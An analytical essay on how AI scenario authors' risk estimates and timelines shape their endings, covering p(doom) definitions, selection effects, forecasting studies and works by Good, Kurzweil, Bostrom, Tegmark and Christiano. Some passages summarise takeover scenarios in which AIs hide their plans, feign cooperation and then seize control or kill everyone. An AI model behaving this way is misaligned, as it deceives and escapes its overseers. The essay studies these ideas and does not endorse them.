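# Who writes AI scenarios, and how the authors' views of risk shape the endings

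## Scenarios, endings and authors' beliefs: the terms and the possible links

An AI scenario is a written account of one possible course of events in which artificial intelligence becomes much more capable than it is today. It tells the events in order, usually with dates, and explains how one leads to the next, unlike a bare prediction such as "AI will do most office work by 2035". The ending is the state of the world when the scenario stops. In some scenarios, everyone is dead by then. In others, AI systems run the world while people live on, people keep control of very powerful machines, or life goes on much as before.

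Most of the widely read scenarios come from a small group of researchers in AI safety (the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm), current and former staff of AI companies, think tanks and a few technologists. The author pool is everyone who has published a scenario. Many of them have also said publicly how likely they think a disaster is and when they expect advanced AI to arrive, so it is possible to examine how far their stated beliefs explain their endings. More pessimistic authors probably do write gloomier endings, but a scenario can end badly for several other reasons, some of which apply to authors who give fairly modest estimates of the risk.

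AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend, and it usually causes the disaster in scenarios that end badly.

### What a probability of catastrophe measures

A person's probability of catastrophe, often written p(doom), is their stated chance that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Sources differ on what counts as comparable. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, a collection of public estimates kept by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, defines the term as the probability of very bad outcomes from AI. Its examples include a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, a cyberattack that causes social collapse, and a nuclear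 war that AI sets off. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay attacking Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses p(doom) to mean the odds of "misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone" and puts it at 2.6%.

Suppose two people agree about everything. Both give a 10% chance to an engineered pandemic that kills a third of humanity, and a separate 3% chance to misaligned AI taking over. Under the first definition the answer is about 13%, and under the second it is 3%, so a reader who sees only the two numbers will think they seriously disagree. The essay's own figure depends on the definition in a similar way. The essay gives maybe an 8% chance that AI will, in the near future, be used in some other way to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and counting that as doom too roughly quadruples its figure for doom.

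People also disagree about whether "doom" includes human disempowerment. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what doom means, and about 80% of the 21 answers left disempowerment out. The sample is too small and self-selected to show what the field thinks, but the split means that a shared definition can't be assumed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) deals with the problem by dividing existential catastrophe into separate endpoints: recoverable disruption or catastrophe, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent human disempowerment, and extinction. It warns that estimates based on different endpoints, time limits or conditions cannot be combined directly. PauseAI also objects that people often leave out the time limit, even though a 10% chance of disaster by 2035 is a very different claim from a 10% chance of disaster ever.

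Conditions are easier to overlook than endpoints, and they can move one person's number a long way. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write the 2025 scenario AI 2027, set out his estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a post on his own blog. He defines a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives push them, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate humanity. Given the effort that companies actually make, he says 20%. And if those AIs do not eliminate humanity, he sees an additional 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential: partly misaligned AI, say, or a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war on the way. If the 30% applies to the remaining 80%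 of cases, the total comes to

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44.

So 50%, 20% and 44% are all defensible answers to "what is your p(doom)?", from one man in one blog post.

Alexander's 20% and the essay's 2.6% reflect a real disagreement, though it takes some work to establish this. The essay uses the broader definition, since it counts disempowerment, yet gives the smaller number, so the choice of endpoint cannot explain the gap. Alexander's figure does assume that AI reaches the point of no return, but this would account for the difference only if he gave AI about a 13% chance of ever getting there. He gives even odds to AGI by 2034 and even odds to the point of no return following within ten years, which together imply a higher chance.

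Some people would prefer to drop the term "p(doom)". One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post about Yudkowsky's objections to the term, complains mainly that it conflates AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by takeover and the loss of all future value, which have quite different probabilities. The same commenter thinks "what is your probability of AI takeover?" is a perfectly reasonable question. Another compares exchanging p(doom) figures to a party conversation in which two people each announce the average of some unknown set of numbers, both say "seven", and leave thinking they agree.

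### Timelines

A timeline is a person's estimate of when a given level of AI will exist. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median year, when the chance reaches 50%, is 2034, but AGI arrives in 2031 in what he calls his modal scenario, the course of events he finds most likely.

This need not be a contradiction. A technology cannot arrive in the past, but it can be delayed by decades, so beliefs about arrival dates tend to have a long tail on the late side. The tail makes the median later without changing the most likely single year (the mode). Taken literally, though, Alexander's figures give the short period up to 2027 as much probability as the seven years after it, which would put the strict mode earlier than 2031. "Modal" here therefore seems to mean a typical storyline rather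 than a calculated peak.

Scenarios have this problem because a story has to happen in a particular year. An author who picks the most likely year will often write a story that moves faster than his median estimate, and readers who assume the story's date is his forecast will think he expects events sooner than he does. Even the most likely year may not be very likely. Alexander's figures leave 25 percentage points for the seven years from 2028 to 2034, or between three and four points a year on average.

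### From belief to ending

Beliefs about risk first affect who decides to write a scenario. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone has an obvious reason to spend months describing in detail how that could happen, while someone who expects AI to spread slowly and be mostly useful has less reason to write and less material for a plot. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people who write, or the things that get written, are not a fair sample.

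An invented example shows how large the skew can be. Of 1,000 people able to write a scenario, 100 hold a high estimate of catastrophe, and 5% of them write one, which makes 5 authors. The other 900 hold a low estimate, and 0.5% of them write one, which makes 4.5 authors on average. People with high estimates are therefore 10% of the 1,000 but about 53% of the authors. Their odds are 1 to 9 in the whole group, and because they are ten times as likely to write, their odds among authors are 10 to 9. Only the ratio between the two writing rates matters, so doubling both would leave the skew unchanged.

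Suppose the high estimate is 60% and the low one is 5%. The average belief is then 10.5% among the 1,000 people and about 34% among the authors, even though nobody has exaggerated.

The writing rates in this example are made up, and the real ones would be hard to measure because nobody keeps a list of the people who could have written a scenario but did not. Selection can also favor optimistic scenarios, since company heads with products to sell and governments that want investment have a motive to describe a pleasant future.

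An author who has decided to write a scenario must then choose its ending. In a second invented example, ten authors each put the probability of catastrophe at 60%, and each writes the ending they think most likely. All ten stories end in catastrophe, although only six would if the endings matched the authors' probabilities. Each author has followed a sensible rule, but together the stories overstate how likely the authors think catastrophe is.

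The same rule also works in the other direction, as Alexander's case shows. He gives the bad outcomes a total of 44%, so his most likely story ends well. In the early 2030s, automated researchers about as good as top humans start working on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. An arms race follows between probes that detect when an AI is deceiving people and AIs that training has pushed into hiding it. The probes win, and by the time superintelligence exists, people can trust it with the rest of the problem. Ten authors with Alexander's beliefs and method would write ten happy endings, although their beliefs imply four or five sad ones. Under this rule, a small difference in belief near 50% can reverse the ending, but a change from 60% to 95% has no effect on it.

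The two filters also compound. If the authors in the first example follow the rule in the second, those who put the risk at 60% write catastrophes and those who put it at 5% do not. About 53% of the stories then end badly, although the population's average estimate of the risk is 10.5%.

Longer stories add another distortion, because the author has to choose at every fork, not only the last. In another made-up case, an author thinks there is a 60% chance that the leading countries race to build superintelligence and a 40% chance that they agree to slow down. A race ends in catastrophe 65% of the time, and a slowdown 10% of the time.

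| Course of events | Chance |
|---|---|
| Race, then catastrophe | 39% |
| Race, no catastrophe | 21% |
| Slowdown, then catastrophe | 4% |
| Slowdown, no catastrophe | 36% |

The author who takes the more likely branch at each fork writes a race that ends in catastrophe. This is the most likely single path, but the total chance of catastrophe is only 43%. The author has therefore written a catastrophic ending in good faith, despite thinking that things will probably turn out all right.

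All of this assumes that authors are trying to describe what will probably happen, and many are not. A forecast scenario is meant to show what its authors think will happen, and a recommendation scenario what they think should happen. A warning scenario shows something to avoid, and can be worth writing even if its author gives that outcome a 5% chance. Purpose can even reverse the expected relation between belief and ending. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% may write a hopeful story because readers most need to see the one unlikely way to avoid it, while someone who puts it at 10% may write about the disaster because readers have not thought about it. An ending is therefore weak evidence of what its author believes unless the author also says what kind of scenario it is, and preferably how likely the ending is.

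Lastly, where a story stops affects how its ending looks. In Alexander's most likely course of events, AI automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and the point of no return falls around the late 2030s or early 2040s. A version that stopped in 2035 would show AGI, a changing job market and humans still in charge. It would look moderate and reassuring, even though Alexander puts the chance that something later goes permanently wrong at 44%. Stopping early also makes bad endings look recoverable. A pandemic that kills a billion people might be followed by collapse or by a slow recovery, and a story that stops in the middle of it doesn't show which. Disempowerment is hard to end on because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, it need not begin with an acute disaster. There may be no particular day on which people lose control, so an author who wants a final scene has to invent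 one.

### From writing back to belief

So far this section has covered how an author's beliefs can shape a story. There is also decent evidence for the reverse, that imagining an outcome in detail can make a person think it more likely.

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) traces the finding to work by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz in 1977. Participants read case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained in writing why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, they judged it more likely after explaining it.

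Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether people must explain an event, or only imagine it, to think it more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but the effect did not appear in their predictions of its season record. In both experiments, some participants also had to explain the outcome they had imagined. This made no difference, which counts against the earlier idea that the effect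 comes from building causal connections. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event's likelihood by how easily it comes to mind.

In a literature review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler confirmed the general pattern but explained it somewhat differently. To explain or imagine a possibility, people temporarily assume it is true and then ask how well it fits the evidence. While doing this, they look for different information, interpret the evidence differently and overlook the alternatives. On this view, any task that makes someone treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it. Writing a scenario is a very thorough version of such a task, and reading one is perhaps a milder one.

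The effect can last, as in a study cited by Hirt and Markman in which people remained more confident of social theories a week after explaining them. But Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) argue in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* that the direction of the effect depends on how easy the outcome is to imagine, so one that people struggle to picture may come to seem less likely. This could matter for AI scenarios, because an ending in which a machine kills everyone with a virus is easy to picture and one in which institutions adapt over forty years is hard to picture, whatever their real probabilities.

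It is unclear how much of this carries over to people who write about AI for a living. Carroll's participants were students who briefly imagined an outcome that the experimenter had assigned. A scenario author picks the outcome, usually because it already seemed likely, and has often held a worked-out estimate for years before writing. Neither of Carroll's experiments tested whether imagining an event changes an estimate of that kind. They give reason to suspect that writing about a catastrophe raises an author's p(doom), but they cannot show that it did so in any given case.

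The closest evidence on experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting, which ran for almost twenty years. (His later forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters", people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.) *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book on the earlier study, describes an exercise in which some of the experts considered whether Canada would break up. Asked the plain question, they gave probabilities that added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then split the question into many detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendum results and levels of acrimony, and asked for a probability on each. The totals averaged 1.58. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many small ideas instead of one big one, had been the better forecasters, but they did worst here,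 at 2.09. When the foxes then adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, they did not return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the level of the other experts.

So expertise doesn't protect people from being swayed by a vivid story. But the exercise inflated estimates for the whole set of stories, and it gives no reason to think that experts drift towards catastrophe in particular. They would do that only if they spent most of their time on catastrophes, which is a claim about what people choose to write.

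In Hirt and Markman's experiments, people who explained two different outcomes made less biased judgments than people who explained one. The second outcome did not have to be the opposite of the first, but it did have to seem plausible. This suggests that an author who works out two endings, as the AI 2027 team did, should be less biased towards either. A happy ending that its authors don't believe in would probably not help much.

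### Whether the arguments are a fair sample

Beliefs about risk come partly from arguments, and the arguments people encounter may already have been selected. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who is sceptical of high estimates, has argued that people find and spread the arguments for catastrophe selectively. Those persuaded by the first arguments are the ones who go on to work in AI safety, where they spend years looking for more, repairing the weak ones and passing on the convincing ones. Hardly anyone makes a career of developing the arguments against catastrophe. A newcomer therefore finds a large, polished body of argument for catastrophe and only a few blog posts against it, and would find much the same if the risk were small. Philosophy of religion shows a similar pattern. Most of its specialists are theists, although most philosophers are not, and the most likely reason is that believers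 are more inclined to take up the subject.

The invented example of the 1,000 people starts with 10% who have high estimates and doesn't explain why they have them. If Sempere is right, some of them hold those estimates because of which arguments happened to reach them, so the problem starts before anyone writes a scenario.

The best reply is that selection explains why somebody has heard an argument, but not whether the argument is sound. If misaligned AI would resist correction, it would do so regardless of who first made the point or what they hoped to find, so a critic still has to say which step of the argument fails. Plenty of effort also goes into arguing the other side, since AI companies and their investors have far more money than safety researchers and a strong incentive to find and publicise reasons to think their products are safe. A reader who discounts one side's arguments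 because of their origins should discount the other side's as well.

That reply seems close to decisive for someone who can check the arguments step by step. It helps much less with a long chain of reasoning about machines that do not exist yet, where most readers and many authors end up relying on how many clever people seem convinced. Sempere's point is about that kind of evidence. Alexander more or less admits to being in this position. He is more optimistic about alignment than most people who think about AI safety, and suspects this is because he does not understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws. As he sees it, most of the specialists who have studied the subject most deeply are on one side, and most ordinary AI experts, most of the public and common sense are on the other. He gives the two sides about equal weight.

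## 1965 to 2015: mathematicians, inventors and novelists, and the first tests of whether the predictor shapes the prediction

From about 1965 to 2015, most people who wrote about machines overtaking humans were mathematicians, engineers, inventors or novelists by profession. They rarely estimated the probability of catastrophe, but they did predict when machines would overtake humans. By 2012, researchers had enough of these predictions to test whether the dates depended on who was predicting.

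### Five authors and their endings

The statistician Irving John Good wrote the earliest of the well-known accounts. He had broken German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and he helped build some of the first electronic computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

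Good's account ends well. It opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and once the machine exists, people need never invent anything again. The filmmaker James Barrat researched Good's life for a book about AI risk. In an extract, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he points out that people who quote Good usually drop his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. Good's longtime assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind. In a biographical note from 1998, about thirty years after his original account, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should now read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

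Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots as intelligent as people would be common within fifty years. In his account, the robots work for people at first, then leave to pursue their own ends, while biological humanity slowly fades. Some people might survive by having their minds copied into computers. Moravec compared the robots to grown children taking over from elderly parents, and thought very little had to be lost.

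Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity* made "the Singularity" a common name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears. Vinge expected this within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the human era to end shortly afterwards, but left open how. Humans might go extinct, or they might use computers to raise their own intelligence and become the superhuman minds themselves. His argument gave him a reason not to be more specific, since nobody can write a convincing plot for characters much cleverer than the author.

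Ray Kurzweil had invented a reading machine for blind people and a music synthesiser before he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Its later chapters describe 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, which makes it the closest of these works to a modern scenario. By 2099 people have merged with their machines so thoroughly that the distinction between them hardly matters. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts the Singularity in 2045 and ends the same way, with very long lives and intelligence spreading into the universe.

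Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out and was alarmed by it. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in 2000, he accepted that computers would be powerful enough by about 2030 for the machines that Kurzweil and Moravec described. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves out of control, and that the robots might replace humans. His essay is a warning scenario that ends with an appeal to give up research into the most dangerous technologies.

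Moravec and Joy expected similar machines to arrive at roughly the same time, and both thought those machines could displace humanity. They disagreed about whether this would be bad. Moravec regarded the robots as humanity's descendants because they would inherit human culture, and he thought it mattered little that they would not inherit human genes. Joy doubted that a person copied into a machine would still be that person, or even human. A reader could not have guessed from their forecasts alone which of them would write the happy ending. Moravec is also hard to place on any scale of p(doom), because he expected and welcomed something close to human extinction, which the usual definitions count as doom.

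Joy's essay contains two early probabilities, both from other people. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil thought humanity had a better than even chance of coming through the dangers of the new technologies. The happy ending of Kurzweil's own book fits those odds, but they also allow a 45% chance of disaster, which readers would not guess from his chapter on 2099.

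### The Maes-Garreau law

Kurzweil's hopes for a very long life were an obvious target for critics, because people who long for a technology may persuade themselves that it will arrive just in time for them.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, that Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had gathered every public prediction she could find that people would be able to move their minds into computers. By his account, every predicted date matched the year in which the predictor would turn seventy. In 2007 Kelly generalised this into a law, named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date still within the predictor's lifetime. *The Maes-Garreau Law*, by AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about the future of AI, records Kelly's admission that the data no longer exist,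 so the original evidence survives only as his retelling of Brooks's account.

To confirm the law, a researcher would need the date of each prediction, the predicted date and the predictor's age, for people of many different ages. Suppose everyone expects to live to 80. If the law holds, a 30-year-old will predict the technology in about 50 years and a 60-year-old in about 20. The main rival idea is that everyone predicts AI about 20 years ahead, whatever their age. Predictions from 60-year-olds would fit both ideas, so the researcher would need predictions from younger people to tell which is right.

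Whether a forecaster fits the law also depends on the milestone. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test (hold a conversation well enough to be taken for a person) by 2029, when he would be 81. That prediction fits the law, but his date for the Singularity, when he would be 97, fits only if one accepts his views on life extension.

### Armstrong and Sotala's test

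*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first systematic test of whether the predictor shapes the prediction. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to humanity's survival, and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had already searched the literature on behalf of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI, roughly what people now call AGI.

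The dates came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a predictor had given a 50% chance, or the middle answer from a group of experts. If someone had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end point, which in this example changes the date by fifteen years.

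Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before they looked at the data. Research on expert judgement suggests that people become good at tasks when they repeat them often and see the results quickly. Nobody who predicts human-level AI gets to do either. A surprising number of the predictions also rested only on the predictor's feelings, including one by Good from 1962 and one by Armstrong himself.

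The predicted dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between experts were common, and seven predictions were for dates beyond 2100. Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions they classed as expert with 33 they classed as non-expert, and saw no difference. The predicted date was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). They concluded that experts added nothing, and that there was some evidence for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away.

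To test the Maes-Garreau law, they kept the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, and measured the gap between that person's expected death and the predicted arrival of AI. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of expected death in either direction. As a crude benchmark, if the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about nine (17%) would land in that window by chance. Twelve is slightly more than that, but far fewer than we would expect if the law held.

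AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the same collection and reaches the same conclusion by another method. The correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait for AI was −0.017, practically zero. Under a strict form of the law it would be strongly negative, because older people would expect a shorter wait. A few very distant dates can obscure a correlation like this, so this result would not be convincing on its own.

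Neither test refutes what Maes is supposed to have found. AI Impacts notes that the motive behind the law is the wish to avoid death, which a copied mind would offer a way to do but a machine that can do an office job would not. The law may still hold for the technologies Kelly proposed it for.

In the 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest, and found a similar distribution of waits for AI in both groups. They took this as a sign that newer predictions might contain the same errors. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the failed group could not contain many long waits, whatever caused the failures. A prediction made in 1990, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it gave AI less than 22 years to arrive.

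### The column that did not mean "expert"

The finding about experts attracted the most attention, and it was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. She explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how someone reached a prediction. One of its values was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who gave only their intuition as a reason and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. That label applied to 62 predictions, the same as the supposed number of experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this had happened.

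Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were each labelled an "expert" at least once and a "non-expert" at least once, depending on whether they gave reasons that time. This overlap makes it less surprising that the two groups predicted the same dates, although Grace estimated that the repeated names made up only a little over 10% of the data.

The life-expectancy test did not use the faulty column, so its result is unaffected. The claim that expertise makes no difference no longer holds, and AI Impacts found differences when it sorted the predictors by what they worked on.

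### Which researchers expected AI soonest

AI Impacts first cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, summaries of surveys, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries collected in a biased way, and it added a few that were missing. It then divided the predictors into four groups: AGI researchers, who work directly on building a machine with general intelligence; other AI researchers, who work on narrower problems; futurists; and everyone else.

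In the table of results, the first two columns of figures cover statements made since 2000. The last two come from a new analysis that Armstrong contributed to Grace's correction.

| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median date for human-level AI | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
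| Futurists | 6 | about 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

These groups are very small. Armstrong's percentages seem to include some statements from before 2000, and they fit groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 people. If those sizes are right, the 13% in the bottom row is one person.

The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers comes from comparing the two largest groups. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* shows that the gap appears throughout the range, from about five years between the members of each group who expect AI soonest to at least sixty between those who expect it latest. About 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher.

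Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, calls the sorting quick and imprecise, and says it relied mostly on a colleague's knowledge of the people involved. The colleague did not think he had looked at the dates first, but he probably knew some of them already. If he was readier to call someone an AGI researcher or a futurist because that person expected AI soon, part of the gap comes from the sorting. The recorded dates can also be later than people actually expected, because AI Impacts used the year from which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not. Someone who said only that AI would exist by 2100 was recorded as 2100, even if they privately expected it in 2040.

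Even if the gap is real, it has several possible causes. AGI researchers may know something that others don't yet. They may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people generally do. Or the field may attract people who already believed that AGI was close, which is the selection effect again, this time in the choice of career. Grace found it hard to imagine that selection explained none of the gap. She also tried to tell the explanations apart by comparing how each group's predicted dates were distributed, but found that all of them would produce about the same distributions.

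AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection, so that selection into AGI research makes predicted dates at most about two decades earlier. But if working on AGI teaches people how hard it is, those who enter the field may have started out even more optimistic than their later predictions suggest, and selection could account for more than the whole gap. In a Future of Humanity Institute survey, people in computer science and people in other academic fields gave fairly similar answers, which is some evidence against large differences between professions.

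### How much the choice to publish moves the date

Every statement in the collection came from someone who chose to speak or whom someone else thought worth recording. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why this should favour early dates. People who expect AI in ten years are more worried or excited about it than people who expect it in a hundred, so they have more reason to write a book. Publishers prefer alarming books. Record-keeping can also add to the bias unintentionally. Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and an early version of the collection recorded only Kurzweil's side as a prediction.

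The same thing can happen without a clerical error. If ten authors each write a book about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 will include it. Even a careful reader of all ten books would then find only the early dates.

To estimate the size of the effect, AI Impacts compared seven surveys, in which people answer because someone asked them, with public statements from roughly similar groups. The dates from three surveys were later than those in the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. The date from one survey was two years earlier, and those from the other three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts concluded that the choice to publish probably makes the median date too early, by less than a decade.

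That estimate is uncertain, and AI Impacts itself calls the comparison rough and non-rigorous. One set of interviews appears on both sides of it. The largest difference by far, 23 years, is between a survey median of 2085 and a date of 2062 for the public statements of "others". But AI Impacts elsewhere gives that group's median since 2000 as 2101, which would put the survey 16 years *earlier* than the statements. Another flaw could make the comparison understate the bias. Surveys often ask for the year in which AI becomes more likely than not, while a public statement may name a later year that the speaker merely happened to be discussing. Statements would then look later than the speakers' real beliefs.

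If these figures are even roughly right, which researchers were in the sample mattered more than whether they had volunteered their views. Volunteering may matter more for scenario authors, though, because a scenario can take months to write, while the public statements include passing remarks that took a minute. AI Impacts argues that writing something that takes as much work as a book makes sense mainly for people with a strong interest in promoting a particular message. That suggests a larger bias among them, but nobody had measured it.

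### Dates without endings

All of these tests concerned when AI would arrive. Dates are much easier to compare than endings because they are already numbers. Armstrong and Sotala listed scenarios as a separate type of prediction, giving the example of economist Robin Hanson's claim that cheap, easily copied AI would cause mass unemployment, but they left that type for later papers.

AI Impacts came closest to the question of endings when it suggested checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. If they do, wishful thinking might be affecting the dates. The check would require a record of how each person expected things to turn out, made at the same time as the prediction, because people can change their minds, as Good did. The dates can't replace that record. Kurzweil expected machines to match people by 2029 and Joy expected computers powerful enough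 for this by about 2030, so their dates were almost identical even though their outlooks differed.

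## 2014 to 2022: philosophers and safety researchers become the main authors

Before 2014, most people who wrote about machines overtaking humans had another career. Between 2014 and 2022, the best-known scenarios increasingly came from people whose job was to study AI risk, many of them at institutes founded since 2000. They were more willing than earlier writers to think in probabilities, but they rarely included one in the scenario itself. Many also chose the kind of ending before they began writing, because they wanted to explain how AI could go wrong or, in one large contest, how it could go right.

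### Bostrom's takeover and Tegmark's twelve outcomes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when he published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book's best-known scenario takes up only a few pages. Programmers build and improve an AI until it is better than they are at AI design, and then it improves itself. It makes a long-term plan and hides it, behaving cooperatively while it gathers resources, and stops pretending once it is strong enough to win openly. Bostrom suggested that it might kill everyone at once with nerve gas or insect-sized robots, made by tiny factories it had secretly spread around the world. He added that a superintelligence could probably think of a more effective method.

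Elsewhere in the book, many AIs compete with each other, human wages collapse, and the economy may end up enormously productive with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. Several chapters discuss how people might keep a superintelligence under control, which would allow a very good future. Bostrom argued that an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) was a plausible default outcome of building superintelligence, but he gave no percentage. He came closest in a 2002 paper, where he thought it would be misguided to put the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes below 25%. He reported surveys in which experts gave a median of 2040 for human-level machine intelligence, but he thought their answers left too little probability for much later dates.

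The most famous extinction story of the period therefore came from someone who had published no probability for it, though a warning scenario does not require one.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, before publishing *Life 3.0* (2017). The book opens with a short story in which a team inside a technology company secretly builds a superhuman AI. The team uses the AI to make money, then build a media empire, then gain political power, until the team effectively runs the world. The story ends with the AI still under its makers' control.

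Later in the book, Tegmark lists twelve possible outcomes for the next several thousand years. In some, a superintelligence rules people kindly, guards them from a distance or keeps them like animals in a zoo. In others, people keep it as a slave or prevent anyone from building it, for instance by returning to simpler technology. Humans die out in three of the twelve: AIs wipe them out, AIs replace them as their "descendants" (much as Moravec had imagined), or humans destroy themselves before superintelligence exists.

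Three of Tegmark's twelve outcomes end in extinction, but that 25% share doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was. He could have split one of the pleasant outcomes in two and lowered the share to 23% without changing his views. He wrote the list to make readers decide which future they wanted, so he didn't need to rank the outcomes by likelihood. In 2025, he put the chance that a race to build AGI would end in humans losing control of the Earth at over 90%. Readers could not have inferred that estimate from the list, and he may not have believed it in 2017.

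### Christiano and Branwen on how it could go wrong

Paul Christiano was a safety researcher at OpenAI when he published "What failure looks like" in March 2019. He thought catastrophe probably wouldn't match the popular picture of one malicious AI surprising its makers and quickly overpowering them, and he offered a two-part picture that he considered more realistic.

The first part happens slowly. Companies and governments train AI systems to pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of what people want, such as less crime. For a while this works well enough. As the systems become more powerful, the gap between the measure and the real goal grows, and people gradually lose the ability to correct it.

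The second part ends abruptly. Training accidentally produces AIs that seek influence, because performing well in training helps such an AI gain it. These AIs behave well as long as doing so serves that goal. Eventually the world depends on so many of them that it could not recover if they all stopped cooperating at once, and then a shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, causes them to stop.

In an interview with AI Impacts later in 2019, Christiano guessed that the failure to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, though he said he had made the number up. He published more detailed figures in April 2023, in "My views on 'doom'". He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%. The 20% consisted of 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive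 war. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that period at 46%:

22% (takeover) + 9% (most people die for other reasons) + 15% (some other permanent mistake) = 46%.

On these figures, most people survive in about half of all takeovers. The standard ending, in which the AI takes over and kills nearly everyone, gets only 11%.

Christiano's story ends badly because he had asked what would happen *if* people failed to align AI. He could have written the same two parts whether he put the risk at 2% or 80%. Readers can therefore learn from the story how he thought a failure would happen, but practically nothing about how likely he thought it was.

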